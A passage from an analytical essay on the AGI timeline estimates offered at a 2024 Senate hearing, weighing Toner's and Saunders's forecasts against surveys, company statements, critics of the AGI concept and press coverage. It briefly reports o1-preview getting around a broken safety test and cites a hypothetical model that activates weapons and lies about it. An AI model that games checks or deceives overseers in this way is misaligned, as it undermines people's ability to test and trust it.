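Saunders gave his own estimate, while Toner described what other people believed. Her written testimony names seven companies with an explicit goal of building AGI: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. She wrote that many of the scientists and engineers involved think they could build it in a decade or two, while a smaller group thinks it could take "as little as 1-3 years". In her opening statement she named only the first three companies and was a little more cautious. According to Hendrix's transcript, she said that many people inside them "think they might reach" AGI in 10 or 20 years, and that some believe it could be one to three years away.

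By Toner's account, the longer estimates were more common. Counting from the hearing, they would put AGI's arrival between 2034 and 2044, compared with September 2025 to September 2027 for the shorter estimates.

Toner didn't say how many people "some" meant. Her sentence would be true whether one researcher in 30 or one in three thought AGI might be three years away. The two groups can also overlap, because "as little as" describes the earliest date a person takes seriously, which may be well before the date they think most likely. Saunders took three years seriously but thought it would probably take longer, so Toner could fairly have counted someone like him in both groups.

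Toner cited no survey of staff. Saunders supported her account of OpenAI when he told the senators that "a lot of people inside of OpenAI" talked about similar things. The senators had to rely mostly on her word for the other six companies.

Toner's contacts may not have been typical. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, advising policymakers and grant makers on AI, and employees who worry about advanced AI are more likely than their colleagues to discuss it with someone like her. But she had less reason than most people in her position to promote the industry's views. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she said she had been the only OpenAI board member with strong professional roots outside the West Coast. Losing her reputation in Silicon Valley would therefore have hurt her less.

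### Why she thought the government should prepare

Toner first argued that the people building AGI were serious about it, although policymakers often treated it as science fiction or marketing. Company staff had seen more than ten years of steady progress and believed it would continue. The researchers who made ChatGPT saw it as one step in years of work, though it may have looked like a single leap to the public.

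Toner also said that many of these people think AGI would be dangerous. At a minimum, it would be a powerful tool that could do great harm in the wrong hands, and some company leaders fear that nobody could control it. She quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of things going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. Altman had described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". Such remarks make it harder to dismiss the whole subject as advertising, although warning that a product might be too powerful to control also advertises its power.

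She then argued that researchers had no agreed, scientifically grounded way to measure how close the companies were to AGI, compare the capabilities of different models or assess their risks. Experts disagreed wildly about what would come next and had no neutral way to settle the matter.

When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked about the difference between systems that think and systems that act, Toner said companies were already adding software to chatbots so that the chatbots could act on their own. The results were still "pretty basic", but the engineers she spoke to were excited about them, and an early aim was an assistant that could book a flight or schedule a meeting. She also recalled a much harder test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, formerly of Google and by then at Microsoft, which was to give an AI system about $100,000 and see whether it could turn that into a million. A system that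 did this by running a business would have shown some of the independence that OpenAI's definition of AGI requires. A single success wouldn't prove much, though, because the system might just have made a lucky investment.

Nobody has a good measure of how fast the field is approaching AGI, so neither the company staff Toner cited nor the sceptics can know whether it is three years away. The staff's expectations show what experienced people believe, but they aren't based on a measurement that outsiders lack.

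Toner wrote that even if the short timelines were wrong, human-level AI within a decade or two was a real possibility that called for significant preparation now. Suppose it takes five years to pass a law, hire inspectors and develop reliable tests. If AGI is ten years away, a government that starts now has five years to spare, while one that waits five years has none. If AGI is three years away, even a government that starts now will be late, but it will have made some progress.

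Companies often answered that it was too early to regulate because the science of AI safety was still young. Toner thought this was a poor reason to wait. She told the senators that the companies were in effect admitting they did not know how their systems worked or when those systems would become smarter than people, while profit and competition still drove their decisions. The systems already affected hundreds of millions of people.

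A stronger objection is that a government can't prepare for everything that might happen within 20 years, and bad rules could slow useful research or help China catch up. Toner agreed that Congress should consider both risks. But she said China was already regulating AI fairly heavily, faced serious economic problems and was scrambling to keep up with the United States. She also thought some rules encouraged innovation. For example, credit card security improved when banks had to pay for fraud. Her case is therefore much stronger for modest measures that would be useful even without AGI, which is how she described her proposals, than for burdensome ones that make sense only if AGI is close.

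Toner thought Congress should prepare whether or not AGI arrived soon, but her opinion of OpenAI's precautions depended on the timing. When Hawley asked whether the company was doing enough to vet its products and protect the public, she replied that it depended entirely on how fast its research progressed. She had serious concerns if OpenAI's "most aggressive predictions" were correct, but said they might well be wrong, in which case she was "somewhat less concerned".

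### What company leaders and staff said publicly in 2024

Some people in and around the companies had given early dates for AGI under their own names. In June 2024, The New York Times reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2027. The same month, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

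Altman published *The Intelligence Age* six days after the hearing. He wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Two thousand days from then would end in March 2030, and three thousand in December 2032. In October, Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

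By contrast, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in a 2024 interview that reaching human-level AI by his own research plan would take at least a decade and probably much longer.

| Person | Position at the time | Date | What he was predicting | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Had left OpenAI in April | June 2024 | AGI | 50% by 2027 |
| Aschenbrenner | OpenAI had fired him in April | June 2024 | AGI | "strikingly plausible" by 2027 |
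| Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possible in "a few thousand days" |
| Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | October 2024 | Powerful AI | As early as 2026, possibly much later |
| LeCun | Chief AI scientist at Meta | 2024 | Human-level AI | At least ten years, probably much more |

These statements support Toner's report that some insiders had very short timelines, and LeCun's shows that others did not. But they can't show how common each view was, because people with a striking forecast are more likely to publish it. Only Kokotajlo gave a probability. The others, like Saunders in his prepared statement, said what was possible or plausible but not how likely it was.

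They were also predicting different things. Amodei had said on a podcast in 2023 that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person, even after an hour's conversation. That test is much easier than doing most jobs, and the powerful AI described in his 2024 essay would have to do more still, but a listener could easily report his remark as a prediction of human-level AI by 2026. If Toner's contacts had similar thresholds in mind, some of their early dates may have referred to systems well short of OpenAI's definition of AGI.

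Several of these people had a financial reason to sound optimistic about progress. On 2 October 2024, nine days after Altman's essay, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. Amodei ran a company that also needed investors, and Aschenbrenner had started an investment firm focused on AGI. These interests are a reason to give more weight to people who had less to gain, though they don't make the forecasts insincere.

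Kokotajlo is the best example. He refused to sign OpenAI's agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. He had also held his view for some time. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, an online guide, reports that his median estimate for transformative AI in a 2023 discussion was 2027. The term usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Like Saunders, though, he had left OpenAI partly because he thought it was unprepared, so his view may not have been typical of its staff.

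Google is harder to place. After the hearing, TIME quoted Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, as expecting AI to pass human level in the "mid-2020s". The online guide reports that in 2023 he gave this an 80% chance of happening within 13 years. That estimate leaves a 20% chance of a date after about 2036, and fits Toner's 10-or-20-year group at least as well as her one-to-three-year group.

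### Researchers and forecasters outside the companies

The largest survey available at the time included many people with no stake in an AGI company. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Asked to assume that nothing seriously disrupted scientific progress, the researchers gave, on average, a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047.

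The survey ran in late 2023, before o1. Its 50% date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before, so expert opinion was moving quickly. That date was still 20 years later than Kokotajlo's, partly because the definitions differ. The survey's date was for machines that outperform people at every task, while OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming them at most paid work, which is easier and so must be at least as likely by any given date.

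The answers also depended heavily on the question. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do all human occupations, and the 50% date was 2116. That is 69 years later than the 50% date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, though it's hard to see which occupation would be left at that point. The survey is poor evidence for any particular year, but it is useful evidence that researchers as a group were much less confident of an early date than Kokotajlo was.

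Saunders's "at least a 10% chance" within about three years is similar to the survey's 10% by 2027, but the two figures are for different events. His was for a catastrophically dangerous system, which need not be able to do most jobs. Someone could consistently give his event a 25% chance, AGI 15% and the survey's event 10%, all by the end of 2027. This person would agree with the survey's average and still expect danger considerably sooner than a reader who took Saunders's minimum as his actual estimate.

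The two figures also came about differently, since Saunders gave his own minimum and the survey combined many people's answers. An average of 10% could mean that nearly everyone said about 10%, or that half said 1% and half said 19%. The match between the numbers therefore doesn't show that AI researchers in general agreed with Saunders.

Forecasters and well-known researchers outside the companies disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive, according to the online guide. In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave AGI a 50% chance by 2041. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that year, predicted 5 to 20 years, with little confidence. In the discussion where Kokotajlo gave a median of 2027, Ajeya Cotra's was 2036 and Ege Erdil's was 2073, though all three had studied the question closely.

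People outside the companies also held the 10-or-20-year view. Toner quoted a 2024 paper in *Science* in which Yoshua Bengio and others wrote that people should take seriously the possibility of AI outperforming humans in many critical areas "within this decade or the next". The one-to-three-year estimates were much further from outside opinion. Staff may have had better information, since they could use models before release. They may also have taken their jobs because they already expected AGI soon, and then spent their days among colleagues who agreed. Toner's testimony isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

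The public may have been more inclined to expect AGI soon than Toner suggested. TIME cites a July 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which most Americans said they expected AGI within the next five years. Many had probably given the term little thought, so the poll is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. But it suggests that the disbelief Toner described was stronger in Washington than among voters.

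### Toner's later views

In April 2025, Toner returned to the subject in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, the first essay of her newsletter, *Rising Tide*. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, reproduces the opening, which describes the earlier debate. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years and wanted to start preparing. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in, say, the next 30 years, and wanted to concentrate on existing problems such as bias and surveillance. In 2016, one author needed 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

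Toner thought this had been a sensible disagreement, but that the dates had since moved. *Forethought's Broad Timelines* takes up her point that 10 or 20 years, once a short timeline, had become a long one. It gives Erdil, a prominent sceptic of short timelines, as an example of someone with long ones, but even his median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045, within a working lifetime. His 2023 median of 2073 was for transformative AI, a different event, so the two figures don't show that he moved his estimate by 28 years.

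The longer forecast in Toner's Senate testimony is more important than it first appears. If people who expect AGI late now expect it in 10 or 20 years, a government that ignores the shortest forecasts still has a reason to prepare.

One reader of the forum post objected that timelines had shortened mainly among people Toner knew in tech circles. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them, and they had laughed. The reader suggested that the physicists might not know the latest AI, or that people in tech might not know enough physics to see how hard the job was. Both could be true. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI, which gives the objection some support. But someone who expects a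 new method to succeed in 15 years could have given the same answer, so the result doesn't show when respondents expect AGI.

Toner also avoids the term AGI where she can in the essay, writing that it "tends to confuse more than it clarifies" because experts use it so differently. She preferred "human-level AI", which sounds vaguer and so prompts people to ask what the system is human-level at. Later that month, she published another essay, about how good AI might get at tasks beyond maths and coding, a question o1's contest results had left open.

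In a May 2025 talk, *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, Toner set aside AGI timelines and estimates of the chance of catastrophe as less productive subjects. She instead discussed how far current methods could go, how much AI could speed up AI research, and whether AI would remain a tool. The first two questions account for much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects current methods to stall, and AI to help little in finding better ones, will expect AGI to be far off. On the second question, Toner noted that Google had used its Gemini model to make model training 1% faster. This saved the company millions of dollars, but it was a long way from AI doing the research by itself.

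Toner made her own prediction in The New York Times' *Where Is A.I. Taking Us?* (2026), which asked eight people for their biggest bet about AI in five years. She expected systems that could clearly contribute at the cutting edge of several scientific fields, "but that you still wouldn't trust with planning summer camps for your kid". It isn't clear whether a system with such uneven abilities would count as "roughly as smart as a human", the definition of AGI she had given the Senate.

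## The view that a date is the wrong question

When Blumenthal invited predictions at the end of the hearing, Harris and Mitchell both declined to name a date. Mitchell thought the question was too unclear to answer, and Harris thought Congress could do its job without an answer.

### Why Mitchell would not compare AI with humans

According to Hendrix, Mitchell said she did not know "what it means for an AI system to have human level intelligence", although she had worked for years on evaluating AI. She did understand what it means for a system to do well at many tasks that matter to people. But she thought it was a mistake to group those results together and conclude that the system is "basically like humans".

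A system might know tax law better than most accountants but plan a day trip worse than most ten-year-olds. No single level of ability would describe it, and whether it counted as human-level would depend on which tasks someone cared about more.

Mitchell wrote in her testimony that "general purpose" is also a myth, or a way of being unclear. Developers gather as much data as they can, and the data happen to contain many tasks. When they call the resulting system general, they mean only that they haven't listed the tasks. She was wary of the word "learn" too, because it suggests that a model picks up a skill as a person does, and she compared training to pressing dough into a mould.

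She wanted developers to build systems for stated tasks, partly because such systems are easier to test. In cancer screening, for example, a missed tumour may be much worse than a false alarm, so a tester should measure how many real cancers the system finds. Her testimony includes a grid for foreseeing harm, with the people involved, intended and unintended, on one axis and the contexts of use on the other. A team could fill in most of this grid for a system that reads chest scans in hospitals, but it would be harder to fill in for a chatbot that people use for anything they like, because there is no obvious limit to the unintended uses.

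Developers could also choose training data to suit the task. At the hearing, Mitchell compared current practice to baking without a recipe, since nobody has a mature science of how training data affect a model. She applied the same reasoning to catastrophes, writing that a model is most likely to activate weapons and lie about it if its training data contain something similar. She therefore thought the solutions to present harms and existential risks were "largely the same".

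This is the weakest part of her case. She acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether a model can produce something unlike anything in its data. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever succeeds, and o1-preview had already got around a broken safety test in a way nobody planned. Choosing data carefully would keep out bomb-making instructions, but it might not prevent a model from developing a harmful strategy during training.

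### AGI as a research goal

Mitchell took the objection further in 2025, in a paper written with 15 others for a leading machine learning conference. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that talk of AGI worsens six existing problems in AI research, which it calls "traps". One is the illusion of consensus, in which researchers use the same word and assume they share a goal.

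The paper calls another trap "generality debt", after technical debt, the extra work programmers create for themselves by taking shortcuts. A developer who describes a tool as general can put off deciding what it is for and how to tell whether it works, but somebody has to make those decisions later, with more effort. The paper also lists eight things researchers have meant by generality, including the variety of tasks a system can perform and its ability to learn new ones. A model that could perform a thousand tasks but not learn another would be general in the first of these senses but not the second.

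A third trap is to present a goal as purely technical when it depends on a judgement about what matters. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which gives no weight to someone's unpaid care for a parent. The paper also cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check that figure, but profits don't measure what a system can do. A popular, unreliable chatbot might earn the money, while a system that could do most jobs might earn little if rivals sold an equivalent one cheaply.

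Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the reply that the field only needs a better definition of AGI. They admit they can't rule out a version that avoids the traps. But they think a single unifying goal conflicts with having many specific ones, and that the term "AGI" now attracts too much hype for a careful definition to help. If researchers must have a single goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings". This goal is at least as vague as AGI, although they suggest settling its meaning through democratic deliberation.

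Mitchell has continued to focus on specific harms. In *‘Ethics precedes regulation’*, an Indian Express interview at an event in Cairo, she said that healthcare systems fail more often for women, and in the United States for Black women in particular. She also called for encryption that even the company providing a service cannot break.

### General systems without an agreed name

Other critics see the vagueness as useful to the industry. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that the term helps technology executives avoid accountability while collecting billions in private and public money. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) makes a similar complaint about "super intelligence", which President Trump had just proposed as a new name for AI, and argues that such language misdirects public concern. Both criticisms could be right and AGI could still be close, since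 a company can exaggerate its progress and later succeed.

Company leaders have done little to clarify the term. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that AGI was "a weakly defined term", but that OpenAI was confident of reaching it during Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029 (Altman, 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*). He described it as a system that can tackle "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". He didn't say which problems or how many fields, so it would be very hard to show that OpenAI had missed the deadline.

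The following year, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put himself at "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said AGI had already arrived, but his test was modest. It required only that an AI agent create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building Nvidia. The two men may have disagreed more about the word than about the technology. TechRadar's *Forget Skynet, the AI we already have is dangerous enough* quotes Huang as calling such milestones "kind of senseless at this point".

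A commentary in *Nature* also declared that AGI had arrived, because language models perform well enough across enough fields. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that this is circular. Engineers design the models to produce language that seems intelligent, so that language can't prove the models are intelligent. Salvaggio, who co-wrote the 2025 paper with Mitchell, wants plain descriptions of what the machines do. His argument works well against judging a model by its conversation, but less well against testing its results, because a correct program works whether or not thought produced it.

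A more practical reply to Mitchell is that companies are building general systems, whatever anyone calls them, and that these systems can do specialised work, as OpenAI's general-purpose models did at the 2025 programming Olympiad. Mitchell may be right that companies should build narrower systems, but Congress still has to decide what to do if they don't.

As Toner argued, Congress does not have to settle the definition of AGI before it acts. She recommended transparency rules, research on measurement and safety, independent audits, whistleblower protections, more technical expertise in government and clearer liability, none of which requires a definition. Mitchell asked for several of the same measures.

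Mitchell's objection also allows some forecasts. One could ask when an AI system will enable a person with one introductory biology course to make a known pathogen. That question specifies a task and a user, and researchers could, in principle, measure the result. Saunders's estimate of a 10% chance of a catastrophically dangerous system is closer to this kind of forecast than his statement about AGI, though he would have needed to say what the system could do.

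### Harris's case for acting without a date

Harris told Blumenthal that the answer "might not be that important for you", and Blumenthal agreed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had invited Harris to conferences with hundreds of people who had devoted their careers to stopping AI from wiping out humanity. Harris found it hard to decide whether they were right, but he found almost no disagreement with them on policy. Like him, they wanted liability for AI companies, licensing, registration and provenance (records of where content came from).

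If he is right, senators who worry about extinction and senators who worry about deepfakes can vote for the same law without settling their argument. Harris (2024) argued in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* that voluntary restraint fails, which is another reason to act on any timeline. In 2018, Facebook set out to reduce the number of viral videos on its platforms, and TikTok supplied them instead. He also warned that lobbyists ask for "shall" to be changed to "may" late in the process, which makes a law voluntary.

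However, agreement on a list of headings may itself be an illusion of consensus. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules should come with a licence, Harris said that AI systems should not harm people, discriminate or give harmful advice. Two people could both tell Harris that they favoured licensing but disagree about what to license. Someone worried about bias would want to license a small program that screens job applicants, while someone worried about extinction might exempt it and license only the few companies that train the largest models.

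His list also leaves out measures that mainly one side wants. Sinha recalls the 2023 open letter, coordinated by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a pause on "giant AI experiments". A pause makes more sense to someone who expects a catastrophe soon than to someone whose main concern is biased hiring software.

### Rules that do and don't depend on timing

A duty to label AI-generated content supports Harris's claim. He told Kennedy that companies could use a visible notice, which is easy to crop out of a picture, or a pattern hidden in the pixels, which is harder to remove. People already use AI to imitate political candidates and defraud the elderly, so labels would be useful now, and they would still be useful whether AGI arrived in 2027 or never. A senator therefore doesn't need a view on AGI to vote for the duty. The state of the technology does affect how lawmakers should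 write it, since Mitchell noted that hidden marks able to survive alteration were still a research problem.

The harm from model theft depends on what the stolen model can do. A thief would gain very little from a model no more capable than those anyone can download, but the theft of one that could help plan a biological attack might endanger millions of people. Saunders warned the senators that a foreign government could steal an advanced system before its developer understood the danger. Each country would then fear that the other would use it.

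Suppose companies need two years to meet a strict security rule, and Congress can impose it either now or in three years. Waiting leaves models unprotected from the end of the second year to the end of the fifth. The table shows the chance that a dangerous system first appears in that period, assuming the same chance every year.

| Chance of a dangerous system within three years | Chance that it first appears during the extra unprotected period |
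|---|---|
| 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 17% |

The chances of a theft would be lower than these figures. But an official who believes the first row might reasonably wait for cheaper security, while one who believes the last would find it hard to justify waiting. They want the same rule but disagree about when to impose it because they have different timelines.

Harris gave a reason to err on the early side. Anyone can download an open model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and he said that after a release "you never get them back", which is also true after a theft.

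The starting date of a testing law raises a similar problem. Toner described a lack of agreed measurements, so a law that took effect at once might force companies to pass tests that nobody trusts. If it took effect after five years instead, Saunders's minimum estimate of 10% within three years would imply about a 16% chance of a dangerous system arriving first. Toner wanted Congress to prepare stronger oversight that it could introduce quickly or slowly as AI advanced. Harris's argument therefore helps lawmakers choose which rules to pass first, but not how strict to make them or how soon they should apply.

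### Saunders's proposal to measure danger

To get around the problem, Saunders suggested that developers test their systems for particular dangerous capabilities and that the law add requirements "only when that point is reached". Companies would know the requirements in advance. Toner called such arrangements "if-then commitments" and noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had voluntary versions. Saunders wanted a law because a company that had invested billions of dollars in a system might otherwise release it despite unresolved safety concerns.

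His proposal addresses much of Mitchell's objection, since it replaces AGI with specific capabilities. It could also appeal to someone who expects no dangerous system for 50 years, because companies would have to do little beyond testing until then.

But the extra requirements must begin early enough for companies to meet them. Suppose a test gives scores from 0 to 100, a system becomes dangerous at 80, and installing proper security takes 18 months. If scores rise by 20 points a year, the work has to start when the score reaches 50. If they rise by 40 points a year, it has to start at 20. Testing only every six months could delay the response by another half-year, which lowers the starting points to 40 and 0, so in the faster case the requirements would have to apply immediately.

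Lawmakers would therefore still need a forecast, though an easier one. They would have to estimate how quickly a measured capability might rise over the next year or two, and could check the estimate against recent results. They would also need to leave a margin for sudden jumps like o1's on the AIME maths exam.

Saunders's proposal would also rely on tests that can answer questions such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, which OpenAI's tests of o1-preview left unclear. Researchers need to develop better tests before a dangerous system exists, and a government that may have only three years should spend more on them now than one that can count on thirty.

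## How senators and the press received the estimates

Blumenthal brought up the shortest estimate before any witness had spoken. According to Hendrix, he said in his opening remarks that AGI within 10 or 20 years was no longer far off and that "one to three years has been the latest prediction", and he concluded that there was no time to lose.

Blumenthal had probably taken these figures from Toner's written testimony, which attributed the shorter range to a smaller group. But he made it sound as if a new forecast had replaced an old one. Toner gave both ranges again a few minutes later and didn't correct him.

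### What the senators asked about

None of the other six senators mentioned the estimates, and nobody asked Saunders why he thought three years was plausible.

Hawley had the best opportunity to question the estimates when Toner told him that her view of OpenAI's precautions depended on whether the company's most aggressive predictions were correct. He could have asked what those predictions were, or how earlier ones had turned out. But he was short of time, and he instead asked her why competition with China was no excuse for Congress to do nothing. Hawley valued these witnesses because they had no financial interest in making AI sound wonderful, and he used their testimony to check what Altman had said about safety. He didn't apply the same suspicion to the timelines, although early AGI is one of the most attractive things a company can promise its investors.

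Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, wondered how the government could regulate an industry it didn't understand. He said the government had built the atomic bomb itself, but private companies were now developing quantum computers. He had met an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose job was to keep trying to prove that one company's quantum computing effort didn't work. Mitchell told Durbin the government could hire experts, but large technology companies were offering them pay packages worth a million dollars. She suggested that officials could work inside the companies under confidentiality agreements.

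Senator John Kennedy wanted plain answers about notice, licensing and liability. He asked why existing law wasn't enough for harm from AI, and Toner replied that it was very unclear which of the companies involved in a product would be responsible. He also told the witnesses that the American people didn't understand them and that he often didn't either.

Amy Klobuchar had two bills on AI imitations of candidates and feared the Senate would not vote on them before the presidential election, which was seven weeks away. She also asked Mitchell about AI companies that train their models on journalists' work without paying for it.

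Alex Padilla asked about a recent agreement under which OpenAI and Anthropic would let the government's US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. Toner and Mitchell both welcomed it, though neither knew the details. Toner expected much of the testing to happen in private, so Congress would have to ask the institute whether it had the access, money and staff it needed. Padilla did not ask whether such tests could inform timeline estimates, though they might eventually provide better evidence than the opinions of former employees.

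Marsha Blackburn was mainly concerned with privacy, including Meta's plan to train AI on British users' public posts. She was also the only senator to use the term AGI in a question, when she asked Toner about systems that can act. Toner replied that these systems were still basic. Blackburn did not ask how they could progress from booking flights to doing most jobs within three years, but went on to talk about Tennessee's musicians and then ran out of time.

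The senators had ordinary reasons for not challenging the estimates. Time was short, a vote was under way on the Senate floor, and Blackburn complained of running back and forth between hearings. None of the senators argued outright against regulating AI, so they had little to gain by questioning a date that made regulation seem more urgent.

A follow-up question asking Saunders to name the "significant gaps" he mentioned could have made the forecast more useful by giving Congress a list to check each year. Senators can also send witnesses written questions after a hearing, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's page for this hearing has only the four prepared statements.

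### Blumenthal's answer to his own question

When Blumenthal invited predictions, he called the date of human-level AI "the 64 billion question". He said companies would put such a system on the market even if it arrived before there were standards. Saunders gave his 10% figure, and Blumenthal called on Harris without asking where it came from. Toner, whose testimony contained the range Blumenthal had quoted at the start, did not answer.

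When Harris played down the importance of the date, Blumenthal told him he was "absolutely right", since people were already abusing AI and Congress needed to act now. He added that if someone told him not to worry for five or ten years, "I wouldn't believe that person anyway", because being wrong would be disastrous.

That is a good reason not to rely on a reassuring forecast, but not a reason to think it is false. A person could be 90% sure that AGI is more than ten years away and still want Congress to prepare for the other 10%. Blumenthal was also stricter with long forecasts. He was ready to reject one before anyone had made the case for it, though he had repeated the one-to-three-year estimate without asking what supported it.

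He then compared AGI to a pandemic. About a hundred years had passed between the last two great pandemics, he said, but the second could have come after five or ten. The arithmetic supports this. If the chance of a pandemic is 1% each year, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is almost 10%, which is plenty of reason to prepare. But people can estimate the chance of a pandemic from centuries of past outbreaks, and AGI has no such record. The comparison is useful to a senator who already has a probability in mind, but he can't use it to judge whether Saunders's estimate was reasonable.

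### What earlier witnesses had said about timing

The subcommittee had heard about timing at earlier hearings. In May 2023, Altman said that AGI "may take a long time, I'm not sure", according to *Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI*. That July, the witnesses were Amodei, Bengio and Russell. The printed record of their hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), contains several different forecasts:

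| Witness in July 2023 | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI that could help many more people carry out large biological attacks | A substantial risk in two to three years |
| Amodei | Truly autonomous AI | Later than that, but perhaps not much later |
| Bengio | Human-level AI | "Within a few years or decades" |
| Russell | AGI | "On the horizon", in the view of many researchers |

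Amodei said his first estimate came from six months of work by Anthropic and biosecurity experts on whether AI could supply the specialised knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, including steps that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic's tools could already fill in some of these steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected that if AI kept improving at the same pace, it would fill in the rest within two to three years. He urged Congress to have restraints in place by 2025 or 2026, and saw some chance that it would need them in 2024.

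Amodei's forecast was more useful than the one Saunders gave in 2024, because he named a particular ability, explained how his company had measured it and gave a date. But it relied on progress continuing at the same rate, and "substantial risk" could mean 10% or 50%.

Amodei also used his dates to judge the policy of moving AI chip production to the United States. Most advanced AI chips depended on factories in Taiwan, and he thought the move would take five to seven years. If dangerous systems were two or three years away, the new factories would open too late.

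Bengio said he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. The progress behind ChatGPT had changed their minds, and he was especially worried that it might be only about five years away. Russell defined AGI more strictly than OpenAI does, requiring machines to match or exceed people "in every relevant dimension". He said language models did not meet that standard but were a piece of the puzzle, though nobody yet knew how they fitted in.

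Blumenthal simplified these forecasts as well. He told the three witnesses that they all seemed to agree that superhuman AI was not decades away, and that it was "perhaps just a couple of years away". None of them had said so, and the estimate closest to two years, Amodei's, was for AI that helps people misuse biology. Amodei repeated that autonomous systems would take longer, and Bengio said it could be a few years or a couple of decades, because "research is impossible to predict".

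Blumenthal made much the same mistake at both hearings. In 2023, he applied the shortest estimate to a more powerful kind of AI, and in 2024 he presented the shortest estimate as the current forecast. This is a clear example of the lost qualifications that Leach found across the six hearings, though in 2024 he heard the claim from a critic of the industry. The "latest prediction" wasn't very new, because Bengio's range had already run from a few years to decades, which covers both of Toner's ranges.

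Klobuchar took the short estimates seriously in 2023, almost 14 months before the hearing with Saunders and Toner. Russell told her that he had spent three years negotiating with a large social media company for access to its data, but the company had backed out. She replied that "we don't really have 3 years to spare on AI", and he agreed.

Blumenthal had also taken more interest in the evidence in 2023. He noted that Anthropic had worked with leading biosecurity experts for months, while another company had apparently used graduate students for the same kind of test. He asked whether the law should require testers to be properly qualified. Amodei broadly agreed, but warned that even well-meant tests could prove unreliable. Nobody asked similar questions about the evidence Saunders cited, o1's biology results and its supposed gold medal, though they would have been just as useful.

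### How the press reported the three years

The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* took its title from Saunders's prepared statement. The title leaves out the words just before the quotation, in which he called this "plausible", but the article quotes the whole sentence, including his mention of significant gaps. It also repeats his claim about the gold medal without checking it.

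TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* began with the threat from human-level AI. It reported the three-year estimate and the significant gaps, but it shortened a quotation from Toner in a way that changed its meaning. At the hearing, she gave two ranges, one to three years and 10 or 20 years, before describing how dangerous people in the companies believed AGI would be. TechTarget joined the beginning of this passage to the end without marking the cut. This removed both ranges and left only the statement that many companies thought they could reach AGI "soon", which fits one to three years much better than 10 or 20.

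Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry Discussed in Senate Judiciary* (2024) covered only the protection of employees who report problems. Princeton CITP's account focused on whistleblowers, research and independent oversight, and listed AGI among several harms that worried the senators.

| Account | Main subject | Gave the three-year estimate | Mentioned "significant gaps" | Gave the 10% figure |
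|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | AGI and OpenAI's safety practices | Yes | Yes | No |
| TechTarget | The threat from AGI and the lack of federal policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Princeton CITP | Recommendations for oversight | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower Network News | Protection for whistleblowers | No | No | No |

The first two articles gave the earliest date Saunders thought plausible, but none of the four reported his remark that AGI would probably take longer than three years.

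Timing may partly explain this. Saunders gave the three-year estimate in his opening statement, which was also available in writing, and the 10% estimate in the last few minutes of the hearing. TechTarget quoted only from the opening statements. Timing is a weaker explanation for The Decoder, which also reported Mitchell's point that people who work on safety are less likely to be promoted. She said this during the later questions, so the writer had followed at least some of them.

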